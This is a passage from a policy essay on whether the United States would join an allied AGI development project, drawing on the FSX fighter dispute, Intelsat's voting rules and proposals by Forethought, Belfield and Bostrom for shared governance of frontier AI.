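| Flight control computer | No source code |
| Engine | Finished engines, without design or manufacturing data |
| Radar and electronic warfare systems | Only data on how they communicate with other computers on the aircraft |

The flight control software kept the F-16 stable in fast manoeuvres and could also have been useful in airliners. Japan had to either write its own software or do without it.

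The Air Force then went through more than 10,500 documents. It released 92%, withheld 540 and edited another 251, according to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends*. When Mitsubishi, the lead Japanese company, asked for 250 of the withheld documents in September 1990, it got only about a fifth, and half of those were edited. American engineers working in Japan had to pass on their skills without revealing anything on the forbidden list, and engineers from both countries complained that the rules were too strict. The Air Force even reviewed the notes the American engineers wrote for their Japanese colleagues, and 18% of its 631 reviews ended in refusal.

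By 1992, development costs were about 70% above the original estimate of $1.1 billion, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992). American companies eventually received about $1.2 billion of development work. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) valued their promised share of production at another $4.1 billion, but warned that the Air Force's monitoring could not ensure they would get it. The value of the technology coming back from Japan was uncertain, and the program had strengthened Japan's aerospace industry. Japan still does not rival Boeing in large airliners, but it is hard to know whether the controls are part of the reason.

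#### What the dispute says about relative gains

Washington's fear changed the terms of the project but didn't stop it. The Pentagon had proposed joint development because Japan would otherwise have built the fighter alone, leaving American companies with little of the work. Because that alternative looked so poor, the argument was about how much to share. The United States shared most of the documents but withheld the software and engine data it thought mattered most.

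It is harder to judge how much of this was about relative gains. The demand for 40% of the work could have been ordinary haggling, since any government that wanted jobs would have made it. The limits on technology are better evidence, because withholding source code did nothing to make the fighter better or cheaper. But they cost the United States little, since Japan was paying. And if Japan had used the code to take sales from Boeing, the United States would have suffered an absolute loss, so some of the apparent concern about relative gains was probably concern about future absolute losses.

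The case also suggests that Powell's condition is too narrow if "force" is taken literally. Officials in Washington worried that Japan would turn its gains into market share, though hardly anyone there expected to fight Japan. That worry can be enough to make a leader cautious, even with an ally it has promised to defend.

Snidal's argument fits the timing better. For most of the Cold War, the United States shared military technology generously with Japan because a stronger Japan helped it against the Soviet Union. By 1989 the Soviet threat was fading, and *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* describes officials applying controls designed for the Soviet bloc to an ally. If the same holds for AI, the United States will be more willing to share with Europe and Japan while China is close behind than if China dropped out of the race.

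### Satellites and high-definition television

*Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno's study of how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy, compares the FSX with two other disputes. In one, the Japanese government was buying satellites from domestic companies to help them learn the business. In 1989 the United States named this an unfair practice under a trade law that threatened sanctions. In 1990 Japan agreed to open its purchases of non-research satellites to foreign bidders. American companies could then sell more satellites, and their Japanese competitors lost a protected market in which to catch up.

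The other dispute was over high-definition television (HDTV). Japan had an early lead, and many people in Washington feared that whoever dominated HDTV would then dominate semiconductors. The Pentagon's research agency offered some money. The Economic Policy Institute (1989) described the agency's work on HDTV and chipmaking as an unprecedented attempt to protect commercial manufacturing in the name of national defense. But the Bush administration rejected a large program to match Japan's, mainly because it disliked government choosing which industries to support.

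Mastanduno found that officials worried about relative gains in all three cases, but that the worry affected policy much more on aircraft and satellites than on television. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and all involve one country and one ally within a few years. But they show that k is not a fixed property of a state. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon had different aims for the same fighter, and the outcome depended partly on which department the president listened to. An AI project would probably set off a similar argument that also involved the companies that own the models.

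The HDTV case also shows that a government can badly misjudge a gap it fears. In 1993 Beltz, a research fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, used HDTV to criticise industrial planning, arguing that commercial success depends on things planners can't predict, such as whether people will want products that don't yet exist. Japan's HDTV system was analog, and American companies overtook it with digital ones. If the American government had spent heavily to copy Japan in 1989, it might well have ended up with an analog system too.

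### Whether advanced AI raises the stakes

A lead in fighters or televisions is usually temporary, but some people fear that a lead in AI could become permanent once AI speeds up its own development. In Grieco's terms, this would make k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, very large. Suppose the leader would gain 10 from the project and lose 100 if it were permanently dominated, and sharing its methods would raise the chance of domination from 10% to 25%. Sharing would then add 15 to its expected loss, which is more than the 10 it would gain.

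James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even AGI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a country with vastly better AI still couldn't safely invade China, Russia or the United States, so the leader would have less reason to treat every month of its lead as vital.

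Fearon's argument covers invasion better than lesser forms of pressure. A dominant AI power could perhaps ruin its rivals' industries or interfere in their politics without risking a nuclear war. Even if Fearon is right, that may not matter if governments believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false fear of a disarming strike could still provoke an attack. Beliefs also matter when a government decides whether to join a project. If it can't see its rival's unreleased models, it has to guess how much the rival would gain, and a cautious government will guess high.

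The main counterargument is that advanced AI could also harm everyone. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and that the results could escalate from faulty products to catastrophe. An accident that hurt the leader and its rival equally would create no gap between them, so k would not affect how much the leader wanted to avoid it.

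Avoiding such an accident can outweigh the fear of being overtaken. If the project in the earlier example, which brings the leader 10 and its partner 20, also halves a 20% risk of a disaster in which each would lose 100, it is worth another 10 to both. The leader's gain rises to 20 and its partner's to 30, but the gap stays at 10, so the leader now refuses only if k is above 2 instead of 1. If the leader thinks the project would not make a disaster less likely, it does not count the extra 10 and still refuses when k is above 1.

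## What the leader would get in return and whether it needs to join to get it

Supporters of an allied project say the United States would gain more than a lower risk of disaster. Belfield (2024) lists shared costs, access to chips and talent, and a structure that would make the project safer and less alarming to rivals. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's design, adds that partners would help stop any one person or group from taking too much power. Both also expect a longer lead over China, which would give developers time to slow down and test dangerous systems.

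Each benefit is a reason to join only if the United States lacks it and can't get it another way while giving up less. If American companies can buy chips from Taiwan without giving Taiwan any say over AI, they don't need a joint project to get chips.

### Sharing the cost

Belfield compares frontier AI to particle physics. As accelerators grew, they became too expensive for a single laboratory, then for a university, and finally for a small European country, so governments pooled their money and built CERN near Geneva. Belfield expected AI to go the same way, with each generation of models costing about ten times as much as the one before:

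| Generation | One training run | The cluster of chips to run it on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

The figures from GPT-5 on are predictions in 2023 dollars, and OpenAI's later models may not match the generations that share their names. Belfield thought the largest companies might be able to afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but only by "betting the company". For comparison, big industrial companies such as Exxon and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were investing $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

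American companies now invest on that scale. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put Amazon's plans for 2026 at about $220 billion, those of Google's parent Alphabet at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. The total, up to $740 billion, would pay for a GPT-7 cluster in one year unless the cost fell near the top of Belfield's range. The four companies won't spend it on one cluster, because they compete with each other and much of the capacity serves customers.

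Allies would add fairly little money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. In its design for a joint project, the United States would invest 52% of the money and the other eight founding members would invest 15% between them. On a $1 trillion run, those eight would pay $150 billion, which is less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026. The US government would pay at least $520 billion for work that private investors now fund. Unless those investors stopped funding it, joining on these terms would cost American taxpayers more than staying out.

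Belfield's version avoids most of this problem because it is a partnership with the companies, whose investors would keep contributing. Belfield also suggests that lenders might charge less if several governments each borrowed a moderate sum than if the United States borrowed the whole amount. This would help the United States only if it had to borrow.

The case for sharing costs would be much stronger if private money ran short, and there are signs of strain. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The largest training runs Forethought considers would cost about $10 trillion, too much for any company. But the US government could do a lot alone before it needed foreign money. Forethought's own suggestions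 include promising to buy large numbers of chips in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental restrictions, none of which requires an ally's consent.

### Securing the chips

The United States depends on other countries for chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the silicon wafers used for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. American subsidies have brought some production home, but Belfield doubted they would end the dependence, because TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production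 in Taiwan.

Despite this dependence, American companies have so far obtained most of the world's AI chips, and no supplying country has received a say over AI development in return. Washington has instead tried to protect the supply through trade policy. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The seven countries that first signed its founding declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

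The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, called it an important addition because of ASML, but noted continuing tension over restrictions in the MATCH Act, an American bill. The EU joined the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan has guest status (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*) and has issued a joint statement with the United States on the declaration (Stimson Center, *All-In on AI*).

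The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promised each other very little. They "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals to frontier models, and say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies behind the AI economy. They set up no votes or common budget, and no signatory has to supply another. Washington adds separate agreements with individual countries. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls this arrangement "hub-and-spoke" and praises it for letting the United States draw on each partner's strengths. It also means partners often bargain with Washington one at a time.

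Partners get access to American technology in return. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The United States rescinded the rule in May 2025, and as of March 2026 it had attached no licensing requirements to the access it promised under Pax Silica, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. A government with that view is unlikely to think it must give its suppliers a vote.

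The newest agreement, the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026, went somewhat further. The United States and nine partners agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of the national rules that protect them, and proposed five working groups, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as a message to China just before a summit between the U.S. and Chinese presidents. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, did not.

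It also has little public money. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about a three-thousandth of what the four American companies plan to invest in 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

These arrangements seem to be enough while suppliers want to sell and the United States wants to buy. They would be much weaker in a severe shortage, or if an ally used its position as leverage. Forethought thinks a joint project could secure firmer promises that the United States would get new chips first, that TSMC and ASML would expand production and defend themselves better against cyberattacks, and perhaps that nobody else would get the best chips. Washington could get some of this with an ordinary contract.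 Belfield also suggests promising to buy the next generation of chips in advance, which any large customer can do.

Exclusive sales would be harder to secure because suppliers would have to give up other customers, although Forethought thinks a large enough increase in demand could make up for the loss. The Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes could achieve part of the same result. Participating states would sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI and accept international checks. The Netherlands and Japan could join the agreement without building AI with the United States, though they would then expect some say over who could buy the chips.

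Even a joint project might not cover the most important chip supplier. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to join eventually. Taiwan could still apply for ordinary membership, but the United States would be giving other countries founders' rights partly to secure its chip supply without giving any to the island that makes about 90% of advanced chips.

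### Researchers and a longer lead

Allied countries have many good AI researchers, but American companies already hire them. Forethought argues that as AGI gets closer, foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build something that would leave the United States wholly dominant. This worry is plausible but so far hypothetical. Good pay and easier visas wouldn't address it, but giving the researchers' own governments a real say in the project might.

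Forethought also thinks a joint project would find it easier to recruit the best Americans, who might not want to work for their government, and to get them to accept strict security. They can work for private companies today, so this advantage matters only if the alternative is a government takeover. The same is true of several other advantages that Belfield and Forethought claim. A joint project compares well with a secret national one, but the US government has not started a national project, and Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of experience.

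A longer lead over China would be valuable to the United States under almost any assumptions, but other countries have little compute to add. By Epoch AI's figures, if every country except China joined and contributed all its chips, the group would have only a quarter more compute than the United States has alone, and US allies alone would add less.

How much time the leader has for safety work also depends on competition inside the United States. If American companies are racing each other, a three-month lead over China doesn't let any of them safely pause for three months. Forethought's project would deal with this by having its members ban frontier training outside the project. The ban would matter most in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and Washington could impose it by licensing a single developer. That would be a drastic step for an administration that opposes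 heavy regulation, but it wouldn't need a treaty. Allies could help by stopping developers from moving abroad and by refusing chips to countries that ignored the ban.

### Reassuring rivals and restraining Washington

The United States can raise money and buy chips without joining a joint project, but it can't get a rival's trust that way. Belfield argues that a state that expects to lose the race to advanced AI has three choices: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or try to coerce the United States with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. Such a state would be most afraid if one American leader could secretly decide to use AI against it. Belfield thinks it would fear a joint project less, because the American leader would first have to persuade allies and companies to go along, and probably couldn't keep that secret.

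A joint project would also produce records that a national one might not. Its members would have to tell each other when a large training run would start, how much compute it would use and what the safety tests had found. They could give China an edited version of these records without revealing how the model worked. Washington could publish similar records about a national project, but China would have less reason to believe them.

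This argument fits badly with Belfield's plan to consult allies without giving them votes, which is meant to avoid gridlock and keep Washington from being outvoted. Allies without votes could still leave the project or leak what they knew, and they would probably learn of a planned attack earlier than they would from outside. But their presence would reassure China much less if they couldn't block a decision, so the United States would get less of this benefit the more control it kept.

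The same applies to abuse of power at home. During the Manhattan Project, officials kept part of the money in an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Belfield argues that allies and companies would insist on more openness before investing, and that the resulting debate would make reckless decisions less likely. Forethought lists such checks among the reasons for the United States to join.

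It's not obvious who in the United States would see checks by other governments as a reason to join. Citizens who fear that a president might use AI to escape elections and courts would benefit if other governments could stop the project. A president with such plans would certainly refuse to join, and one without them might still find the arrangement insulting. Congress and the courts could impose some of the same checks without foreign involvement, but a determined president might find them easier to ignore than a foreign government that held part of the model's weights.

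Among a private project, a purely American one and an allied one, Belfield ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and preventing misuse, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, but they match the pattern so far, in which the allied project does best on benefits that are hard to buy and that an American government may not want very much.

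Belfield weighs these benefits against two drawbacks. The risk of espionage would be greater, and the United States would have to share decisions, access and profits. Belfield admits that the United States may not want to share any of these, in which case it would need a more expensive and difficult project of its own. Under Forethought's terms, others would own 48% of the project's equity, including 10% for countries outside the project that followed the project's rules.

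### Selling shares instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to give foreigners part of the profits without a new international organisation. He suggests leaving development to one or more companies, probably American, and letting people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough version of the model, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta.

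The shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one illustration, anyone could buy one-vote shares, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would go only to citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. Even rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom argues that a Chinese investor with a stake in the leading American company would have less reason to sabotage it, and that influential Americans with shares would resist attempts to nationalise it.

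Under the corporate model, in which foreign governments own shares in American AI companies, the United States would get several of the benefits of a joint project while giving up less. Foreign money would come in without a treaty, American agencies could still block dangerous products, and the companies would pay American taxes. If a company earned $100 billion before tax, a foreign government that owned 20% of it would have a $15.8 billion share of the profit after the 21% federal corporate tax. The same share of a joint project that paid no American tax would be $20 billion. Bostrom notes that the tax makes the corporate model attractive to Washington and gives other governments a reason to prefer a project like Intelsat.

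Bostrom also thinks the model would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. On a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything), Bostrom estimates that national ownership would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the difference probably wouldn't impress many governments whose citizens own no shares.

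A more serious objection is that shareholders get money but not necessarily access to AI. Bostrom concedes that the United States might restrict exports of the most capable systems for security reasons, and that China would probably continue its own program even if it owned a large stake and trusted Washington to honor it. Dividends would do little to compensate a state that was losing a cyberwar. American law also lets the government block foreign investments or limit foreign shareholders' votes and access to information, so foreigners might end up with no influence.

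Investors would also have to believe that the US government would not take over the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests several safeguards, including treaties and data centers abroad. Another is to give a group of countries cryptographic keys to American data centers, which would keep running only as long as enough of those countries sent regular approvals. Any two thirds of them might, for instance, be able to shut the centers down. Foreign governments would then have a collective veto over American AI, which amounts to shared control. Without such safeguards, the leader would give up little under this model, but no one else would have much assurance.

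Open Global Investment can therefore replace a joint project as a source of money, and it might make some foreign governments less resentful. But it does not commit the Netherlands or Taiwan to supply chips in a crisis, and it gives China no strong reason to believe that the United States won't use AI against it. Partners are unlikely to accept binding obligations, or to vouch for American intentions, unless they have some control over what the project does.

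### If AI starts to improve itself

Whether the United States needs these things may depend on what its leaders expect AI to become. Forethought describes two scenarios. In one, American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity, flight or the internet. In the other, they take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that the economy might double in a year.

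In the first scenario, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing costs, which is a weak reason to join while companies are willing to pay. In the second, Forethought argues, the United States would give up much more because it would expect to gain much more. Other governments that feared losing all their power within a year or two might then withhold chips, attack data centers or even threaten war, and a joint project could remove their reason to do so.

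Higher stakes alone would not persuade the leader to join. In an invented example, succeeding alone is worth 10 to the leader, succeeding in a joint project is worth 6, and there is a 5% chance that other countries will wreck a solo project. Going alone is worth 9.5, so the leader stays out. If AI becomes ten times as valuable, going alone is worth 95 and joining is worth 60, so the leader still stays out. But if the chance of sabotage also rises to 50%, going alone is worth 50 and the leader should join. Forethought's argument therefore depends mostly on how other countries would react and on whether the leader believed them.

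An intelligence explosion could also make the leader less willing to share, because even a short lead would be worth more. Some officials would conclude that they only had to keep the project secret and finish first. They might fail to keep it secret, since the data centers would be enormous and thousands of people would work on them. They would also give up time to test their systems when testing mattered most.

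Forethought thinks that leaders are more likely to be in something like the first scenario, but that a joint project is more likely to come about in the second. American policy in late 2026 looks closer to the first. The State Department refers to a "Super Intelligence" era, but a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to use that term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Pax Silica deals with minerals, ports, chips and investment, much as an earlier government might have dealt with oil.

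## Control as the leader's price for joining

Washington has so far secured chips and minerals from its allies without giving them a say over AI. If it did enter a joint project, it would probably want to run it. It could hold most of the votes, or enough for a veto, and have its own companies do the work. It could also keep the data centers on its territory and the model weights in its custody, and reserve the right to leave.

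Votes matter as long as the members obey the rules. If a member stops obeying them, having the chips and model weights matters more than having votes. A government with all the data centers could then take over the project with only 10% of the votes, and a government with the other 90% would have to ask it to cooperate.

In the 1960s the United States used nearly all of these methods in Intelsat, the satellite organisation after which Forethought named its design for an AI project.

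### Why Washington shared its satellites

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in manned spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the country could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress that May. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States committed to working with other countries before it had consulted any of them or seriously planned how the arrangement would work.

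The United States didn't need other countries' money or technology. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up the satellite system with foreign organisations "as expeditiously as practicable", in the words of COMSAT (1978). COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, as much as the founding agreement estimated the whole system would cost. It had ordered the first satellite before any other government signed the agreement.

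The main reason for sharing was influence. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had announced plans for its own satellite system in 1960. It was working on medium-orbit satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was with Europe. The government wanted geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth. Their ground stations would be simpler, so poor countries could afford them and soldiers could carry them. Officials hoped newly independent states would then connect to the world through an American-led system.

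In an article on American strategy and satellites, Grosselin finds that three administrations put collaboration, especially with decolonizing countries, ahead of short-term profit. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, later testified that Intelsat was also meant to offset Soviet dominance in space and to spread the risk among telephone companies. Some cooperation was unavoidable anyway, because other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

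So the United States shared partly because it was concerned about its relative position. Its rival was outside the project, and it wanted to win over the countries inside. An AI project with allies could have the same appeal if Washington came to see AI as a contest for other countries' loyalty.

### The votes in 1964

The United States negotiated with a small group of rich countries. It kept out the United Nations and developing countries, which would have preferred one vote per country, and insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. The resulting *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* opened for signature in August 1964, and HMSO, the British government's printer, published it in 1966.

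Each member had a quota that fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States got 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Twelve smaller members shared the remaining 9.9%.

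The quotas in the agreement add up to 100% only if the United States has 61.0%. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. New members could receive up to 17% between them, and the original quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, close to the 50.5% that Forethought gives. If it had started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

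A committee of the larger members and groups of smaller ones governed the system and tried to decide unanimously. If it couldn't, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone if members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. For 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and charges, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5.

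At the original quotas, a proposal of this kind needed 61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes. All the other members together had 39, so nothing could pass without the United States. The others could block an American proposal by withholding more than 26.5 votes. The European members had 30.5, so they could block one if they stayed together.

The Europeans could not block every decision indefinitely. For decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the extra votes the United States needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could overrule a united Europe. But their quotas shrank as new members joined, while the requirement stayed at 8.5. At the lowest possible quotas, the three countries would have had 7.1 votes, and the United States would have needed at least one more supporter.

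### An American manager and American rockets

COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system. It proposed the budgets and the types of satellite, chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Of COMSAT's 15 directors, six represented telecommunications carriers, six the public, and the US president appointed three. In an interview for COMSAT History about the later negotiations, Abbott Washburn called the early Intelsat "very much a creature of the United States".

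Members still got more than telephone service. They could use inventions from the jointly funded work royalty-free within the Intelsat system and nominate technicians to help assess designs. When bids were equally good, COMSAT had to try to distribute contracts among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas.

The agreement exempted contractors from sharing inventions or data about launchers, and Europe had no rocket of its own for this work until Ariane in 1979. In September 1965 President Johnson approved the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), under which the United States would avoid helping foreign communications satellite projects that conflicted with the single global system. The White House's revised text, *NSAM 338-R*, applied the same limits to launches.

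An Intelsat member that disliked American control had few alternatives, because the United States could outvote it within the organization and decline to launch a competing satellite for it. Export controls on AI chips could similarly limit the alternatives for members of a joint AI project, since a member that left would need chips to build a replacement.

### The renegotiation

The 1964 terms were temporary, and the agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements meant to take effect by January 1, 1970. Forethought reports that both sides expected Europe's bargaining position to improve as American technological dominance declined. American negotiators therefore tried to make the temporary rules last as long as possible. They got three extra years because the 1964 agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it.

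The United States proposed that no country should have more than 50% of the votes in INTELSAT and that important decisions should need a two-thirds majority. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal papers from October and November 1968, American officials expected the American share to stay above one third for at least three to five years, which would preserve the veto. European governments objected that no country, and no group of two or three large ones, should be able "to prevent or impose a decision" through weighted votes.

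The officials concluded that they could not get a permanent veto but should get something in return for giving it up, such as a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years. They also preferred a rule against vetoes by one or two members to a cut in American votes. The rule would not make it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals, and the officials were almost certain they could find two other members to help oppose anything important.

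The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave them some of what they wanted. It took effect on February 12, 1973, according to the text registered with the United Nations (1981). From then on, no member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. A proposal on a matter of substance could pass in either of two ways:

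- with at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes
- with all the governors except three, however many votes they held

If the United States was at the cap, the others had only 60% of the votes, so it could prevent a two-thirds majority. But it could no longer block a decision alone, because the other governors could use the second route. To block a decision, it needed three other governors to vote no as well, one more than the officials had counted on finding. To pass its own proposal by the first route, it needed another 26.7% of the votes, compared with 12.5% for major decisions before.

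COMSAT kept a management contract for six more years, the kind of compensation suggested in the 1968 papers. The headquarters stayed in Washington. Members also became freer to build separate systems. They had to consult Intelsat first, but it could only make recommendations. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the way the system developed to an interplay of technology and politics, and the voting cap is a good example. American officials accepted weaker rules because other countries objected strongly, at a time when the officials expected the American share of use to fall anyway.

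### Who would vote in "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's design for an AI project, the United States would own 52% of the equity. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, and a simple majority would decide ordinary matters.

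Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include what values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

Nothing could pass without the United States, because the other owners together would have only 48%. Whether the others could stop the United States depends on whose equity carries votes. The draft treaty gives companies no votes. It promises member countries, but not non-members, influence over decisions, although it doesn't clearly rule out votes for the 10% set aside for countries in good standing. The board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment, so countries that received equity without investing would probably have no say.

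| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Support the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| Founders' 67 points and 23 bought by other countries | 58% | 8 of the other 38 points |
| Founders' 67 points and 11 bought by other countries | 67% | None |
| Founders' 67 points only | 78% | None |

If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need about 31% of everyone else's votes for a major decision, almost the same as the 32% it needed in 1964. But if the reserved 10% had no votes and companies bought at least 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale as non-voting shares, the United States would have the required two thirds by itself. It might well start in that position, because Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages, and the founders might be the only voters when the project chose the company to build its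 first model.

Only the rule about founders would then bind the United States, which would have 78% of the votes but still need five of its eight partners to agree to any major decision. Any four partners could block one, and New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's. If each partner decided by tossing a coin, an American proposal would pass about 36% of the time.

The draft treaty lacks that rule. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amending the treaty. If only the founders voted, the United States could therefore rewrite any clause, including the one that puts half the project's compute abroad. MacAskill says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, so the omission may be an oversight. Still, America's partners would need to see that rule in writing more than any other.

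### Binding a leader that ignores the votes

MacAskill also worries that the United States might create AGI with the other founders and then seize the data centers. The draft treaty's main protection is to put half the compute in other founders' countries, so the United States would lose that half if it seized its own. Washington could offset some of that loss by commandeering other compute at home, because about 70% of the world's AI compute is already in the United States.

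Forethought's summary adds kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, but doesn't specify whether one government could use them alone. If so, New Zealand, or a hacker who broke into its systems, could halt a trillion-dollar project. If all nine founding members had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. Requiring six of the nine would avoid both problems, but the switches would still have to work after American soldiers had taken over the project's building.

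Belfield describes a stronger version of this idea as part of a separate agreement on chips. The chips would not begin a training run until every party had approved it cryptographically, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". A government that seized such chips could not use them for a new run without the other parties' approval. Developers would first have to build this feature into new generations of chips without making them much slower or more expensive.

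The summary also proposes encrypting the model weights and distributing parts of them among the nine founders, so that any six could unlock them. One way to do this is to split the key using secret sharing. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two.

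Forethought would use split weights only "if technically feasible". But a data center normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy them. Splitting the key protects a model much better in storage than in use, and the project would want to run its best model nearly all the time.

The arrangement also carries a risk for the leader, because six of the other eight founders could combine their parts and unlock the weights without the United States. The voting rules would forbid this, but the encryption would not prevent it, and the six would have half the project's compute to run the model on. Washington could demand that its own part always be required, but its partners could then be left with weights they couldn't use if the United States walked out. Nobody had to settle a question like this in 1964, because the other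 members could not have launched Intelsat's satellites themselves.

### Consultation without votes

Belfield thinks the United States would accept much less than this, and expects allies to be consulted without getting votes. In Belfield's view, even a mix of equal and contribution-based votes, as in the International Monetary Fund, would risk deadlock or let others outvote the United States.

Allies would still have what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions afterwards and withdraw if the project ignored them. Belfield argues that the United States would therefore have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept.

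An ally that threatened to leave would have more leverage the more it could withhold from the project. The Netherlands, which could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, would have much more leverage than New Zealand, which could withhold very little. The threat would also weaken over time. An ally that left before training could deprive the project of chips or researchers, but once the model was finished, the main effect of leaving would be that the ally lost access to it.

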